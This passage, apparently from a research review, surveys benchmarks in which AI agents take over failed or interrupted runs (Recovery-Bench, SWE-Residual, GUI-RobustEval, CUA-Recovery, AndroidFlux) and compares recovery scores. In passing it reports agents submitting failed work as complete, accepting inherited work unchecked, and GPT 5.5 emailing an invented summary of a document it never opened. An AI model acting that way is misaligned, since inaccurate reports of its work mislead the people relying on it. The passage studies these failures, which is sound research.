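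The planted words were the model's own, so in this test it was detecting a mismatch with the request rather than a foreign style. The verdict also didn't depend on the internal signal for surprise. If agents check their work similarly, they may find it harder to notice their own mistakes than injected ones, because an agent's own wrong count would match the misreading it had stored. But the test used short answers to simple requests, and G. and Lindsey don't know how the effect behaves in agent records, which mix the model's text with large amounts of tool output.

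### Easier to catch, or different in other ways

Foreign text could raise a measured recovery rate by making the model more likely to look for errors. The best evidence is an experiment in which Yee and colleagues replaced ten characters in the text before a wrong number. The typos didn't affect the calculation, but all three models recovered from the wrong number more often. An injection that leaves small flaws around an error can therefore make a model look better at correcting errors than it is.

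Text from another source can change a model's behaviour even when it contains no error. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase correct reasoning, 7.6% of later sentences expressed doubt, compared with 15.3% when the reasoning was unedited. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, including the planted errors. The paraphrases had removed the original's hesitations, and the tested models continued in the more confident style. An injected error written in confident prose could lower the recovery rate in the same way.

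Authorship alone may matter less than these changes in style. In another test, von Recum and colleagues had three models continue each other's altered reasoning. The strongest, QwQ-32B, succeeded on 97.1% to 99.3% of problems, depending on which model had written the beginning, and the weakest succeeded on 65.3% to 67.5%. Changing the author shifted the score by at most 3.2 points for any of the three. But most of the inherited reasoning was correct, so the result may not hold for records full of mistakes.

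The main experiments on resampling, prefill awareness and entropy did not measure whether models correct errors in a task. Yee and colleagues and von Recum and colleagues measured whether models reached the right answer after a planted error, but neither group compared recovery rates for planted errors and the model's own errors at the same step. The direction of the bias is therefore uncertain, and it may differ between recognition and repair. Unfamiliar wording could make an agent express more doubt, which would raise its recognition score, without making it better at repairing the error.

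Researchers can check whether an agent is reacting to foreign wording by planting correct steps in the same wording as the errors. If the agent questions 60% of the wrong steps and 50% of the correct ones, most of its apparent error recognition is a reaction to the wording.

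## Recovery-Bench: restarting agents from failed terminal sessions

In Recovery-Bench, which Letta released in August 2025, agents continue from another agent's failed runs instead of from text that a researcher has altered. They inherit the machine as the failed run left it, so unlike the models in most studies of reasoning errors, they may have real damage to undo.

### From a failed session to a test

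The tasks come from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands into a terminal. Letta built its tests in four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, attempted the tasks on a clean machine.
2. Letta discarded the runs in which it succeeded.
3. For each failed run, Letta replayed the commands to restore the files, programs and settings that the run had left behind.
4. A different model took over and tried to complete the task.

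GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 took over at the end of failed runs, so they could inherit many mistakes at once, and Letta did not have to locate the root-cause step.

The published scores suggest that the clean-start comparison used 89 tasks. Terminal-Bench's *Dataset Registry* lists 80 tasks in the leaderboard version and 117 in a larger pre-release version. If each model attempted each task once, 89 is the only task count up to 117 that gives both individual scores Letta reports, 34.8% (31 solved) and 20.2% (18 solved). These 89 could be tasks that GPT-4o mini had failed, but the count is inferred from rounded percentages.

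### Scores and rankings in August 2025

The five models solved an average of 26.3% of tasks from a clean start and 11.2% in recovery, a relative drop of 57%.

The ranking also changed, with Claude 4 Sonnet falling from first from a clean start, at 34.8%, to third in recovery. GPT-5 was first in recovery but solved only 20.2% from a clean start, which must have placed it fourth, given the average and o4-mini's last place. Letta also found that o4-mini did much better than GPT-4.1 in recovery, despite doing worse from a clean start. *Recovery-Bench*, the workshop version presented at NeurIPS 2025, likewise treats recovery as a distinct measure of performance.

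This is weak evidence for a separate skill. With 89 tasks, a score of 11.2% is about ten solved tasks, and its standard error is about 3.3 points, so two neighbouring models could easily swap ranks by chance. GPT-5's improvement in rank also depends on its low clean score. If something in Letta's setup held GPT-5 back on a clean machine but mattered less in recovery, its rank would have risen without it being any better than other models at repairing mistakes.

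### Separating the environment from the history

Suppose an agent is trying to get a database running. The problem is a blocked port, but the agent blames the password, resets it several times and overwrites the configuration file. A second agent that sees only the machine has to repair the file and find the blocked port. If it also reads the record of the failed session, it can see which file changed, but it has to set aside the first agent's wrong theory about the password.

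Letta compared three versions of the handover to separate these effects:

| Condition | State of the machine | Information about the failed run | Place among the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean start | Clean | None | Best |
| Environment only | Left by the failed run | None | Second |
| Environment and summary | Left by the failed run | Summary of the actions | Third |
| Environment and full history | Left by the failed run | All the actions | Worst |

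If S is the success rate in each condition, the comparison gives

effect of the environment = S(clean start) − S(environment only),

effect of the history = S(environment only) − S(environment and full history).

Both differences were positive, so the altered machine made the task harder, and reading about the failed run made it harder still. Letta calls the environment's effect significant. The text of its announcement ranks the conditions but doesn't give a score for each, so readers can't tell from it which effect was larger.

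Part of the full history's effect may come from its length rather than its misleading content. Sinha and colleagues found that even an error-free history lowered accuracy somewhat. To separate the two, researchers would need an equally long control history with no mistakes.

Letta's design also lacks a condition in which the agent reads the history but works on a clean machine. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested a similar condition in long data-analysis sessions by resetting the code environment and keeping the conversation. The reset slightly improved results where the model had been doing poorly or moderately well, but substantially hurt results where it had been doing well. A reset removes correct intermediate results along with wrong ones, so whether it helps depends on how much of the earlier work was right.

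*Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that, in reasoning tasks with no environment to damage, wrong solutions in a model's context bias its later reasoning towards structurally similar errors, even when the model receives an explicit signal that the solutions are wrong. This supports Letta's finding that the history itself can mislead a model, though the tasks did not involve work on a machine.

### Leftover work that looks finished

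An agent that receives no history can still be misled, because the files suggest what the earlier agent thought the task required. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 198 failed attempts that earlier agents, built on DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models, had submitted as complete. Of these, 165 were from DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, and 33 were from Terminal-Bench. The new agent received the original request and the restored files or machine, but no history and no hint that anything was wrong.

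Li and colleagues compared each agent's score with its clean-start score on the same tasks. In their October 2026 results, the five agents' success rates fell by 20.6 to 53.5 points on DeepSWE and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on Terminal-Bench. Agent rankings on DeepSWE reversed, further evidence that clean-start scores can be a poor guide to how agents handle inherited work.

Damage probably doesn't explain most of the drop on DeepSWE. The median inherited state already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, so the agents usually had less work left than from a clean start. But in 58.9% to 88.2% of failed runs, depending on the agent, the same tests were failing at the end as at the beginning. From a clean start, the same agents passed most of those tests. In one case, an agent inspected the inherited changes, ran the package's own tests and submitted the work without changing a file. When it started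 from scratch, it had passed all 11 of the tests that were failing.

Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias. The agents inferred what remained to be done from the inherited work instead of checking that work against the request. Performance can therefore drop in the environment-only condition because agents fail to recognize errors, as well as because the errors are hard to repair. Recovery-Bench may show less of this bias, because Letta kept failed runs whether or not the agent had submitted them as complete, and some of them probably looked unfinished.

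Telling an agent that something is wrong may not help much either. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restarted 12 models just after natural errors and varied how much each model was told about the error. In one of the three environments, a warning or the location of the mistake made almost no difference. Adding guidance on how to repair the mistake raised corrections from 10 to 70 in 228 runs, but only 37 of those runs met all the requirements for a complete recovery.

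### When the history helps

Later studies disagree with Letta about the effect of a full history. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B while it was fixing software bugs. They froze the code at 181 points and had three models continue, either from the code alone or with the full record of the earlier work. The table shows the share of tasks solved in these June 2026 tests. The last two columns cover the 110 points where the bug was still unfixed and the agent had not broken anything that previously worked.

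| Model taking over | All points, code only | All points, full record | Unfixed bugs, code only | Unfixed bugs, full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 52.5% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 49.2% | 17.3% | 23.6% |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 49.2% | 13.6% | 24.5% |

The full record helped all three models, including Qwen, which was continuing its own work. It also reduced the median number of actions and tool results by 57% to 59%, because the models spent less time working out what had already happened.

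KC and Budathoki's result may differ from Letta's because of how they chose the handover points. They stopped runs at set events, such as the first edit or the first test result, so many of the records contained useful work and few wrong turns. Letta's records all came from failed runs. KC and Budathoki also told the models to treat the record as historical notes and to verify important claims. The effect of a record therefore seems to depend on its quality and on how the prompt presents it.

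Other results are mixed. *ContinuityBench*, presented at ICML 2026, interrupted GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on three sets of tasks, including Terminal-Bench. Average success fell from 41.7% without interruption to 28.0% with it. A summary alone worked better than a summary with the full history in 11 of 18 settings. If neither were better, the summary alone would still do better in at least 11 settings about 24% of the time by chance.

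Agents can also benefit from a failed run's changes without reading its history. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a small model to stop programming runs that seemed likely to fail. The same agent then restarted from the original code and could inspect and apply the stopped run's edits. In August 2026, this raised the share of problems that Qwen3.6-27B solved from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting without the edits raised it only to 66.8%. Wang and colleagues left out the history because they had noticed that written summaries tied the new attempt to the old one's faulty reasoning. Unlike the agents in Recovery-Bench, theirs could ignore bad edits instead of having to repair them.

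### Natural errors from a weaker model

All the failures in Recovery-Bench are natural, but they all came from GPT-4o mini, which was not among the five models tested. Many are probably mistakes that Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-5 would almost never make, so the scores are weak evidence of how well those models would recover from their own failures.

Dokme and colleagues took their errors from ten models, but in most of their tests, too, one agent takes over from a different one. In November 2026, the best of the 12 models they tested completed 16% of recoveries without help.

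In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead used self-takeovers to train a terminal agent with 9 billion parameters. They saved a snapshot of the whole machine at the end of each attempt and had recent versions of the agent continue from their own failures. In October 2026, the agent solved 34.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 28.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning, a difference of about six tasks. They did not compare these failures with another model's, so the gain doesn't show that being on-policy helped.

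### Which failures enter the benchmark

Letta excluded the tasks that GPT-4o mini solved, so the recovery tasks are probably harder than average. This matters if the clean-start scores include the excluded tasks. Suppose GPT-4o mini solves 10 of 100 tasks, and a stronger model solves 26, including those 10. The stronger model then solves 16 of the remaining 90 from a clean start, or about 18%. Comparing its recovery score on those 90 tasks with its clean-start score of 26% on all 100 would add about 8 points to the apparent drop. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same tasks for both scores.

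A failed run may also leave a state that no agent could repair. Dokme and colleagues checked for this before testing any model. Of their 129 errors, they found a working fix for 57, proved that 15 were impossible to correct, and could not determine whether the other 57 were correctable. Without such a check, a low recovery rate may partly reflect permanent damage.

In one of Dokme and colleagues' environments, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error in place, and in some of those the agent never reversed a duplicate payment. Recovery-Bench measures whether the agent completes the task, so it may also count as successes some runs in which the agent worked around the damage.

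Replaying commands can also introduce errors, because the same commands don't always have the same effect. Merrill and Shaw (2025) describe a task in the first version of Terminal-Bench that required downloading a video from YouTube. The site kept changing its defences against automated access, so a solution that worked one day might not work the next. Replaying such a run could leave the machine in a different state from the one the failed agent left it in. Li and colleagues partly guard against this by checking that each restored state still fails the original tests.

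Letta also has a commercial interest in the finding that raw histories mislead agents. It sells software that manages agents' memory, and its announcement recommends context management systems "like those in Letta" as a way to learn from failed runs. This interest doesn't make the finding wrong, but KC and Budathoki's contrary result is a reason not to generalise from Letta's.

The scores also date from 2025, and Letta's list of research posts up to June 2026 includes no later version of Recovery-Bench. In September 2026, the best entry on the leaderboard of Harbor's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* scored 87.4% from a clean start. The tasks are different, so this can't be compared directly with Claude 4 Sonnet's 34.8%, but current agents would probably score much higher on Recovery-Bench than the five models tested.

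## Desktop agents resumed from real mistakes

Recovery-Bench hands over an agent's work only at the end of a failed run. Two benchmarks for desktop agents instead restart the work at a chosen distance from one identified mistake. Bu and colleagues published GUI-RobustEval, with 1,216 test cases, in May 2026, and Hu and colleagues published CUA-Recovery, with 2,250, in October. Both take their errors from agents' real failures, but agents in GUI-RobustEval mostly have to recover from other agents' errors, while each agent in CUA-Recovery's main test has to recover from its own.

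### From a failed run to a test state

The two groups build their tests in nearly the same way:

1. Several agents attempt a set of tasks, and the researchers keep the failed runs.
2. For each failed run, they locate the root-cause step, meaning the earliest action responsible for the failure, and classify the error.
3. They correct any unrelated mistakes before that step, so that the record up to that point contains only one error.
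4. They reset the computer and replay the corrected actions, the wrong action and a set number of the steps that followed it. This number is the takeover depth.
5. They check that the replayed state matches the recorded one.
6. An agent receives the task and the history, with no warning that anything is wrong, and tries to finish.
7. A language model judges from the agent's reasoning whether it recognised a problem. The researchers score completion separately.

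GUI-RobustEval uses failures by 12 agents on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Its takeover depths are 0, 1, 3 and 5. CUA-Recovery uses 619 failures by six agents on longer tasks, with takeover depths from 0 to 25 in increments of five.

The Sweetgreen order described earlier, in which Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history, shows why depth matters. Its error horizon, the delay between the mistake at step 3 and its first visible sign at step 43, is 40 steps. At depth 0, a new agent takes over right after step 3 and can open the order history. At depth 25, it takes over after step 28 and inherits 25 more steps of work that may depend on the mistake. The mistake has no visible sign yet, and the agent sees only the latest 20 screenshots, so it can't see the one from step 3. To recover, it has to suspect that the first agent never looked up the usual order, find out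 what that order was, and correct any choices that conflict with it.

### Finding the root-cause step

For GUI-RobustEval, human experts read the failed runs and decided where each went wrong. Hu and colleagues made errors easier to locate by building tasks with known correct intermediate values. They started from MyPCBench, a simulated desktop with email, banking, shopping and other applications. A language model turned each of its 184 tasks into a graph of operations, such as looking up a record or comparing two amounts. A program then ran the graph on a fresh copy of the databases and recorded the correct value at every point. Hu and colleagues call this record the gold lineage.

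They accepted 135 of the graphs and joined them into longer tasks, so that a value originally given in one task's instructions had to come from work done in another. The resulting 477 tasks combine a median of three original tasks and contain a median of 22 operations.

In the run described earlier, EvoCUA-32B miscounted ten award categories and ordered nine trophies. The gold lineage would include a count of ten and an order for ten trophies. The count is the first value that differs, so the counting step is the root cause. This method works less well when an agent clicks the same button until it runs out of steps, because there may be no wrong value to trace. Human annotators also checked every root cause in the test set.

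It is hard to tell how reliable these decisions are. Two annotators who judged the same runs agreed on whether the task was complete in 89.2% to 98.6% of cases, depending on the agent. Hu and colleagues report no agreement figure for identifying the root cause, which is harder to judge. They also discarded failures whose cause they couldn't resolve, so the benchmark over-represents mistakes that are easy to locate.

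Language models are poor at locating root causes by themselves. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates how much an agent would gain from restarting at different points in a run. Restarting at a point chosen from measured success rates raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step a language model identified as the cause left it about the same or lowered it. In failed runs, the models often chose a step that was too late or chose none at all. They also flagged steps in runs that would have succeeded, which the calculation penalised, so the gap reflects more than their ability to locate errors.

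### Error types and delays

Hu and colleagues argue that the errors in existing training data poorly match the errors agents actually make. They compared the failures in CUA-Recovery with the errors in AgentNet and GUI-Reflection. AgentNet contains people's demonstrations of desktop tasks, including their mistakes. GUI-Reflection contains successful phone tasks into which researchers injected errors.

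| | CUA-Recovery | AgentNet | GUI-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the errors | Agents' failed runs | Human demonstrators | Injected |
| Device | Desktop | Desktop | Phone |
| Average length of a run | 59.7 steps | 18.8 steps | 3.8 steps |
| Share of execution errors | 19.1% | 84.3% (estimate) | 71.2% (estimate) |
| Delay before the error is visible | 17 steps (median) | At most one step | None |

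An execution error is a slip in carrying out a sensible plan. For example, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B typed a social media post into the browser's search bar. Planning and perception errors together caused 57.3% of the failures in CUA-Recovery. GPT 5.5 made a planning error when it emailed a colleague a summary of a document it had never opened. EvoCUA-32B made a perception error when it waited 96 steps for a command to finish, although the command had never reached the terminal. Another 23.5% of the failures were termination errors, in which the agent stopped too early or ran out of steps.

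The comparison figures are estimates from 100 runs in each collection. If each run contributed one error, sampling error would be about four or five percentage points, far too small to explain the gap. But the collections differ in their tasks, devices and lengths, any of which could affect the mix of errors.

GUI-RobustEval suggests that even among natural errors, the mix of error types depends heavily on the tasks and agents. Its errors are all natural, like those in CUA-Recovery, but its tasks are shorter and its agents mostly older. Bu and colleagues sometimes gave a failure more than one label. Of their 518 labels, 226 (about 44%) were for wrong buttons, inaccurate clicks, typing errors or wrong parameters. These roughly match Hu and colleagues' execution errors, which made up less than half that share in CUA-Recovery.

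AgentNet contains natural mistakes, so it is also not evidence about artificial errors. But those mistakes came from people who knew what they were trying to do. Only GUI-Reflection tests injected errors, and its mix of errors follows the templates its designers chose. Different templates could have produced more planning errors.

Delays are even harder to compare. In CUA-Recovery, 78.1% of errors surfaced at least three steps after the root cause. Runs in GUI-Reflection average fewer than four steps, so an injected error there can't stay hidden for 17. For AgentNet, a language model looked for mistakes by comparing the screenshots before and after each action, which can't reveal long delays. In 60% of the CUA-Recovery failures whose error became visible, the evidence first appeared at the final step, so the measured delay is the number of steps the agent had left after the root cause. Hu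 and colleagues also selected tasks partly for how far a wrong value would travel before it conflicted with anything. The agents made these errors unprompted, but the design of the tasks helped determine how long the errors stayed hidden.

The comparison therefore shows that two widely used kinds of error data differ from the failures of current agents on long tasks, but not that injected errors must differ from them.

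The mix of errors affects how well agents appear to recover. Across five agents in GUI-RobustEval, the average success rate was 43.1% after a click on the wrong button and 35.2% after an inaccurate click. It was 12.7% after the agent worked on the wrong file, cell or slide, and 16.7% after it misunderstood the task. Some of these averages cover few failures (23 for misunderstood tasks), but the differences are large. A test made up mostly of misplaced clicks would probably make agents look better at recovery than they are.

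### Recovering from other agents' errors

In GUI-RobustEval, every agent did worse when it took over later. The table shows four of them, and its last column gives the share of cases in which the agent recognised the error in its first thought after taking over.

| Agent | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Error recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
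| Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 40.7% | 30.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% | 46.3% |

Bu and colleagues suggest that later takeovers are harder because the computer has drifted further from the goal and the longer wrong history misleads the agent. Two details of the design may exaggerate the effect. The limit of 50 steps includes the inherited ones, so an agent that takes over later has fewer left. The paper also defines depth 0 inconsistently, once as the moment right after the wrong action and once as a history with no error. If the second definition is right, the drop from depth 0 to depth 1 comes partly from having an error at all. This ambiguity doesn't affect the fall from depth 1 to depth 5, which for GPT 5.1 is from 16.5% to 11.2%.

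GPT 5.1 was not one of the 12 agents that supplied the failures, so the errors it inherited were natural but not its own. Its low scores may also have little to do with recovery, because it may often have known what to do but been unable to click in the right place. In the Jedi system, GPT 5.1 does the planning and a small specialised model works out where to click. Jedi recognised about the same share of errors as GPT 5.1 alone, but completed more than twice as many tasks at every depth.

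Qwen3-VL-Plus recognised the most errors, but it also judged whether errors had been recognised. This probably didn't distort the result much, since people agreed with 97% of the verdicts they checked on its own reasoning.

### Recovering from their own errors

CUA-Recovery returns each agent to states from its own failed runs and gives it up to 100 more steps, so it is one of the few tests whose errors are both natural and on-policy. The table gives the range of results across the six depths. Recovery again means success in at least one of three attempts (Pass@3). The clean-start scores use the same measure but come from the original MyPCBench tasks, which are shorter than those in the recovery test.

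| Agent | Solved from a clean start | States in the test | Errors recognised | Recovered (Pass@3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 69 | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 139 | 18.8–44.0% | 0.0–7.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 175 | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 613 | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 571 | 14.3–25.8% | 0.0–1.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 683 | 14.1–26.1% | 0.0–0.9% |

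Hu and colleagues conclude that agents rarely recover fully from their own failures, and that agents that do well from a clean start don't necessarily notice errors. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of the original tasks but recognised at most 18.5% of its errors, while OpenCUA-72B solved only 5.1% of the tasks but recognised up to 26.1% of its errors.

This doesn't mean that OpenCUA-72B is better at checking its work, because the two agents faced different errors. A weak agent may fail in more obvious ways, while Kimi-K3's failures are the ones left after a strong agent has avoided or fixed the easier mistakes. Self-takeover is a good way to measure how an agent copes with its own mistakes, but it makes agents hard to compare.

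The test also includes only mistakes that an agent has already failed to fix. Hu and colleagues take their states from failed runs and define the root cause as an action that the agent never undid. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and fixes 70 as it works. Only the other 30 can enter the benchmark, and if the agent recovers from six of those, its score is 20%. That score is accurate for those 30 mistakes, but it is a poor estimate of how often the agent recovers in ordinary use.

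Some of the 2,250 states may be impossible to repair. The definition of a root cause requires that the agent could still have completed the task just before the mistake, but not that anyone could complete it afterwards. GPT 5.5 sent the email with its invented summary, and EvoCUA-32B placed its order for nine trophies. Hu and colleagues describe both actions as irreversible, so an agent that takes over afterwards may be unable to get full marks.

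The results for the strongest agents also rest on few cases. A failure that qualifies for a later depth also qualifies for the earlier ones, so at most 13 of GPT 5.5's 69 states can be at depth 20, where it scored 25.5%. One more success at that depth would raise the score by about eight points or more. The score also can't be a simple share of states, because no whole number of successes out of 13 or fewer gives 25.5%.

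Small numbers also make the effect of depth hard to see. Unlike in GUI-RobustEval, recovery did not fall steadily as depth increased. GPT 5.5 scored 20.1% at depth 0, 25.5% at depth 20 and 18.9% at depth 25. The number of states falls from 602 at depth 0 to 231 at depth 25 because Hu and colleagues leave out takeovers that would come after the run ended or the error became explicit. The later depths therefore include only errors that stayed hidden for long, and hardly any termination errors, which come at the end of a run.

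From depth 20 to depth 25, recovery fell for all four agents that had recovered from any errors at depth 20, while recognition rose for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Hu and colleagues suggest that an error's effects become easier to see as they spread, but that its cause becomes harder to find once the original screenshot has left the agent's view. This is plausible, but recognition fell for Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B, and Claude's drop in recovery from 7.7% to zero may come from only one or two states.

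### Recognising an error without repairing it

Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 44.0% of its errors at depth 5, the highest rate in the test, but recovered from none of them. Hu and colleagues found that all six agents succeeded more often in runs where they recognised the error, with an average success rate of 15.6%, compared with 12.2% in runs where they did not. Agents that noticed a problem often left it in place or repaired only some of its effects.

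The difference of 3.4 points isn't necessarily caused by recognition, since errors that are easy to notice may also be easy to repair. The judge also reads only the agent's first three pieces of reasoning after the takeover, although the median error took 17 steps to surface in the original run. It may therefore count a run as having no recognition when the agent noticed and fixed the error later, which could explain some of the 12.2%. The rest may be silent recoveries of the kind that Yee and colleagues found in maths problems.

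These success rates can't be combined with the Pass@3 scores because they use different criteria. A program checks the final result for the success rates, while a language model judges each requirement for Pass@3. One agent succeeded in more than 31% of individual runs, both when it recognised the error and when it didn't, yet no agent's Pass@3 exceeded 25.5% at any depth. Under the same criterion, an agent's overall rate of success in at least one of three runs could not be lower than its rate for single runs. The language model is somewhat strict: in a check of 80 tasks, it passed 15 and human judges passed 20.

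Measuring only full completion also leaves out partial progress. GPT 5.5 met between 54.9% and 68.5% of the weighted requirements, depending on the depth. Some of that credit may be for work that was already complete when it took over.

### Training on natural errors

Hu and colleagues also tested whether agents can learn to recover from natural errors. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continue from the error states in a separate set of training tasks, with hints about what had gone wrong. If it failed, they gave it more detailed hints, and finally let a stronger model try. They kept the first continuation that completed the task, removed the hints, and trained the original model on 8,577 of these recoveries.

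Extra practice on similar tasks could have helped by itself, so as a control, the researchers trained the same model on an equal amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks. The recognition and recovery results are averages across depths, measured on the original model's own failures.

| Training data | Errors recognised | Recovered (Pass@3) | Solved from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
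| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% |

The recoveries helped much more than the successful runs did, so the gain didn't come only from practice on similar tasks. Full recovery remained rare. The control contained no injected errors, so the experiment doesn't show that natural errors make better training material than artificial ones.

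At depth 0, the trained model also recovered from Kimi-K3's failures more often than Kimi-K3 did (16.6% versus 11.6%), although it solved far fewer tasks from a clean start (24.5% versus 66.9%). One possible reason is that a policy is bad at noticing its own mistakes. But the trained model had also practised on thousands of recoveries and Kimi-K3 had not, so either could explain the difference. Lim and colleagues compare self-takeovers with cross-agent takeovers more directly.

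An experiment by Bu and colleagues comes closer to comparing sources of error. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each on 100,000 steps of desktop work. For the first, all the steps came from AgentNet and none dealt with a mistake. For the other two, they replaced 10,000 of those steps with ones in which an error is noticed and corrected, taken from AgentNet for one version and from agents' runs for the other. The table shows how the three models did on GUI-RobustEval.

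| Corrections in the training data | Errors recognised | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 10.4% |
| Of people's mistakes | 17.2% | 11.5% |
| Of agents' mistakes | 26.6% | 19.5% |

Both kinds of mistake were natural, and neither came from the model in training. The agents' mistakes were presumably more like the ones in the test, and one agent, OpenCUA-7B, supplied errors for both the training data and the test, though on different tasks. The corrections also differed in timing, since those in AgentNet immediately follow a slip, while many of those in the agent data come several steps later. The result supports training on errors that resemble the ones an agent will face, but it can't separate the benefit of the errors from that of the corrections.

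### What remains artificial

Even a self-takeover doesn't return an agent to exactly the situation it created, because in both benchmarks the researchers first correct unrelated mistakes. If an agent opened the wrong folder at step 2 and miscounted the trophies at step 9, a test of the miscount starts from a history in which the agent opened the right folder. This makes the cause of a failure clear. But it may also make the agent look more reliable than it would be after its real, uncorrected run, since Sinha and colleagues found that earlier wrong answers made new ones more likely.

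Both groups also rewrite the history, because agents record their reasoning and actions in different formats. They convert every step into a common form and then into the format of the agent that takes over. In GUI-RobustEval, the common form contains a short summary of the action and the code that performs it. Some of the original reasoning may therefore be missing, including the reasoning that led to the error. An agent might then fail to find a miscount that it could have caught by rereading its notes.

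Bu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that the conversion is the same at every depth. Comparisons between depths for one agent should therefore be more reliable than comparisons between agents, because the conversion may harm some agents' formats more than others.

Researchers could check how much these changes matter by resampling the root-cause step from the corrected, converted history. If the agent makes the same mistake about as often as from the original history, the error is still on-policy in the new context. If it almost never does, the test has placed a real mistake in a context where the agent would rarely make it.

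States must also replay reliably, which narrows the selection further. Hu and colleagues turn off automatic updates and notifications and keep only states that match the original run. Lim and colleagues needed saved snapshots for 15 of their 80 phone tasks because replay was not enough.

### Rewinding failed runs

Replay can also undo a mistake completely, which shows how much an agent might gain from perfect repair. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) rewound 83 failed OSWorld runs by EvoCUA-32B. A language model identified the step where each run first went wrong. The agent then made five new attempts each from the beginning, the step before the error, a random earlier step, and a step that a language model recommended.

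The agent did better from every later starting point than from the beginning, especially when it had few attempts. This held even for a random step, so the advantage didn't depend on locating the error exactly. Correct early work seems worth keeping. But rewinding removes the error from both the computer and the history, so the agent has nothing to notice or repair.

Bang and colleagues' main recovery test, by contrast, uses artificial errors. They took successful runs and instructed the same model to go off track deliberately, usually for one step in the shorter version of the test. They then compared agents that continued the task with agents told to restore an earlier state. The instruction raised the success rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points. Without it, EvoCUA-32B restored the earlier state less than 1% of the time.

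These figures measure recovery more narrowly than the two benchmarks do. An agent succeeds only if it returns the computer to its earlier state closely enough that the screen matches and the remaining original actions still complete the task. An agent that fixes the mistake and continues by another route fails. This may explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the instruction, matched the earlier state in 27.0% of cases when it could take two steps but only 6.4% when it could take ten. It may have used the extra steps to finish the task.

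## AndroidFlux: agents repairing their own and each other's errors

AndroidFlux tests whether agents recover better from their own errors or from someone else's, which the two desktop benchmarks can't show. Lim and colleagues gave six agents the same errors from phone tasks, and each agent had made some of them itself.

### Collecting first errors

AndroidFlux is built on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on a simulated Android phone, such as setting a timer. A program checks the phone's final state to determine whether the agent succeeded. Six agents attempted 112 of the tasks, and people read all 672 runs step by step to find the first error in each. Lim and colleagues left out runs whose only error came at the first or last step, then chose one run per task, which gave 80 human-verified cases.

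Another 312 cases come from 21 agents. For these, the model Gemini Flash 3.0 looked for errors and then checked its own findings. Lim and colleagues tuned this process to avoid false alarms. On runs that people had labelled, 90.8% of the steps it flagged were real errors, but it found only about half of all errors. Easy-to-spot errors are therefore probably overrepresented in this larger set, and some of its supposedly correct histories may contain an earlier mistake that the process missed.

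Agents take over just before the first error, just after it, or one step later. In the last case, the researchers first carry out one action from another agent's successful or failed recovery attempt.

Lim and colleagues rewrite the history for the receiving agent, reducing each step to a short past-tense description of the action. They leave out the original reasoning and any stated purpose, and discard descriptions that mention an error or a recovery. This hides most stylistic clues to who wrote the history, but it also means an agent returning to its own error doesn't see its earlier reasoning.

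### States that replay could not reach

Repeating the recorded actions brought the phone back to the same error in 65 of the 80 human-verified cases. It failed in the other 15, mainly because earlier tasks had left traces on the phone. The agents had done the tasks one after another, and some Android menus list recently used apps first. On a freshly reset phone, the order may differ, so a tap in the recorded position can open the wrong app. Lim and colleagues rebuilt these 15 states by hand, saved each as a snapshot of the whole simulated phone, and adjusted details in the history to match.

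Leaving out these cases would have changed the results. Lim and colleagues tested six agents four times each, and all six recovered more often from the snapshot cases (36.7% to 55.0% on average) than from the replayed ones (20.8% to 37.7%). Fifteen cases are too few to say why, but a benchmark limited to states that replay reliably, as all 312 cases in the larger set do, may have an unusual mix of errors.

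Scores also varied by chance across the repeat runs. Even with the same starting states and fixed random seeds, the scores of an agent's best and worst runs differed by 2 to 7 of the 80 cases, or 2.5 to 8.75 percentage points. One reason is that the simulator sometimes takes a screenshot halfway through an animation, so the agent doesn't see exactly the same thing each time.

### The cost of the history and the cost of the error

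The checkpoint just before the first error helps separate the effect of that error from other effects of a takeover, such as the unfamiliar history or the smaller number of steps left. If an agent does worse from this checkpoint than from a clean start, those other effects are the cause. Any further drop at the next checkpoint comes from the error. The table shows success rates on the 312 model-verified cases.

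| Agent | Clean start | Just before the error | Just after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3-32B | 61.5% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 60.6% | 41.3% | 28.2% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 46.2% | 41.3% | 31.7% |
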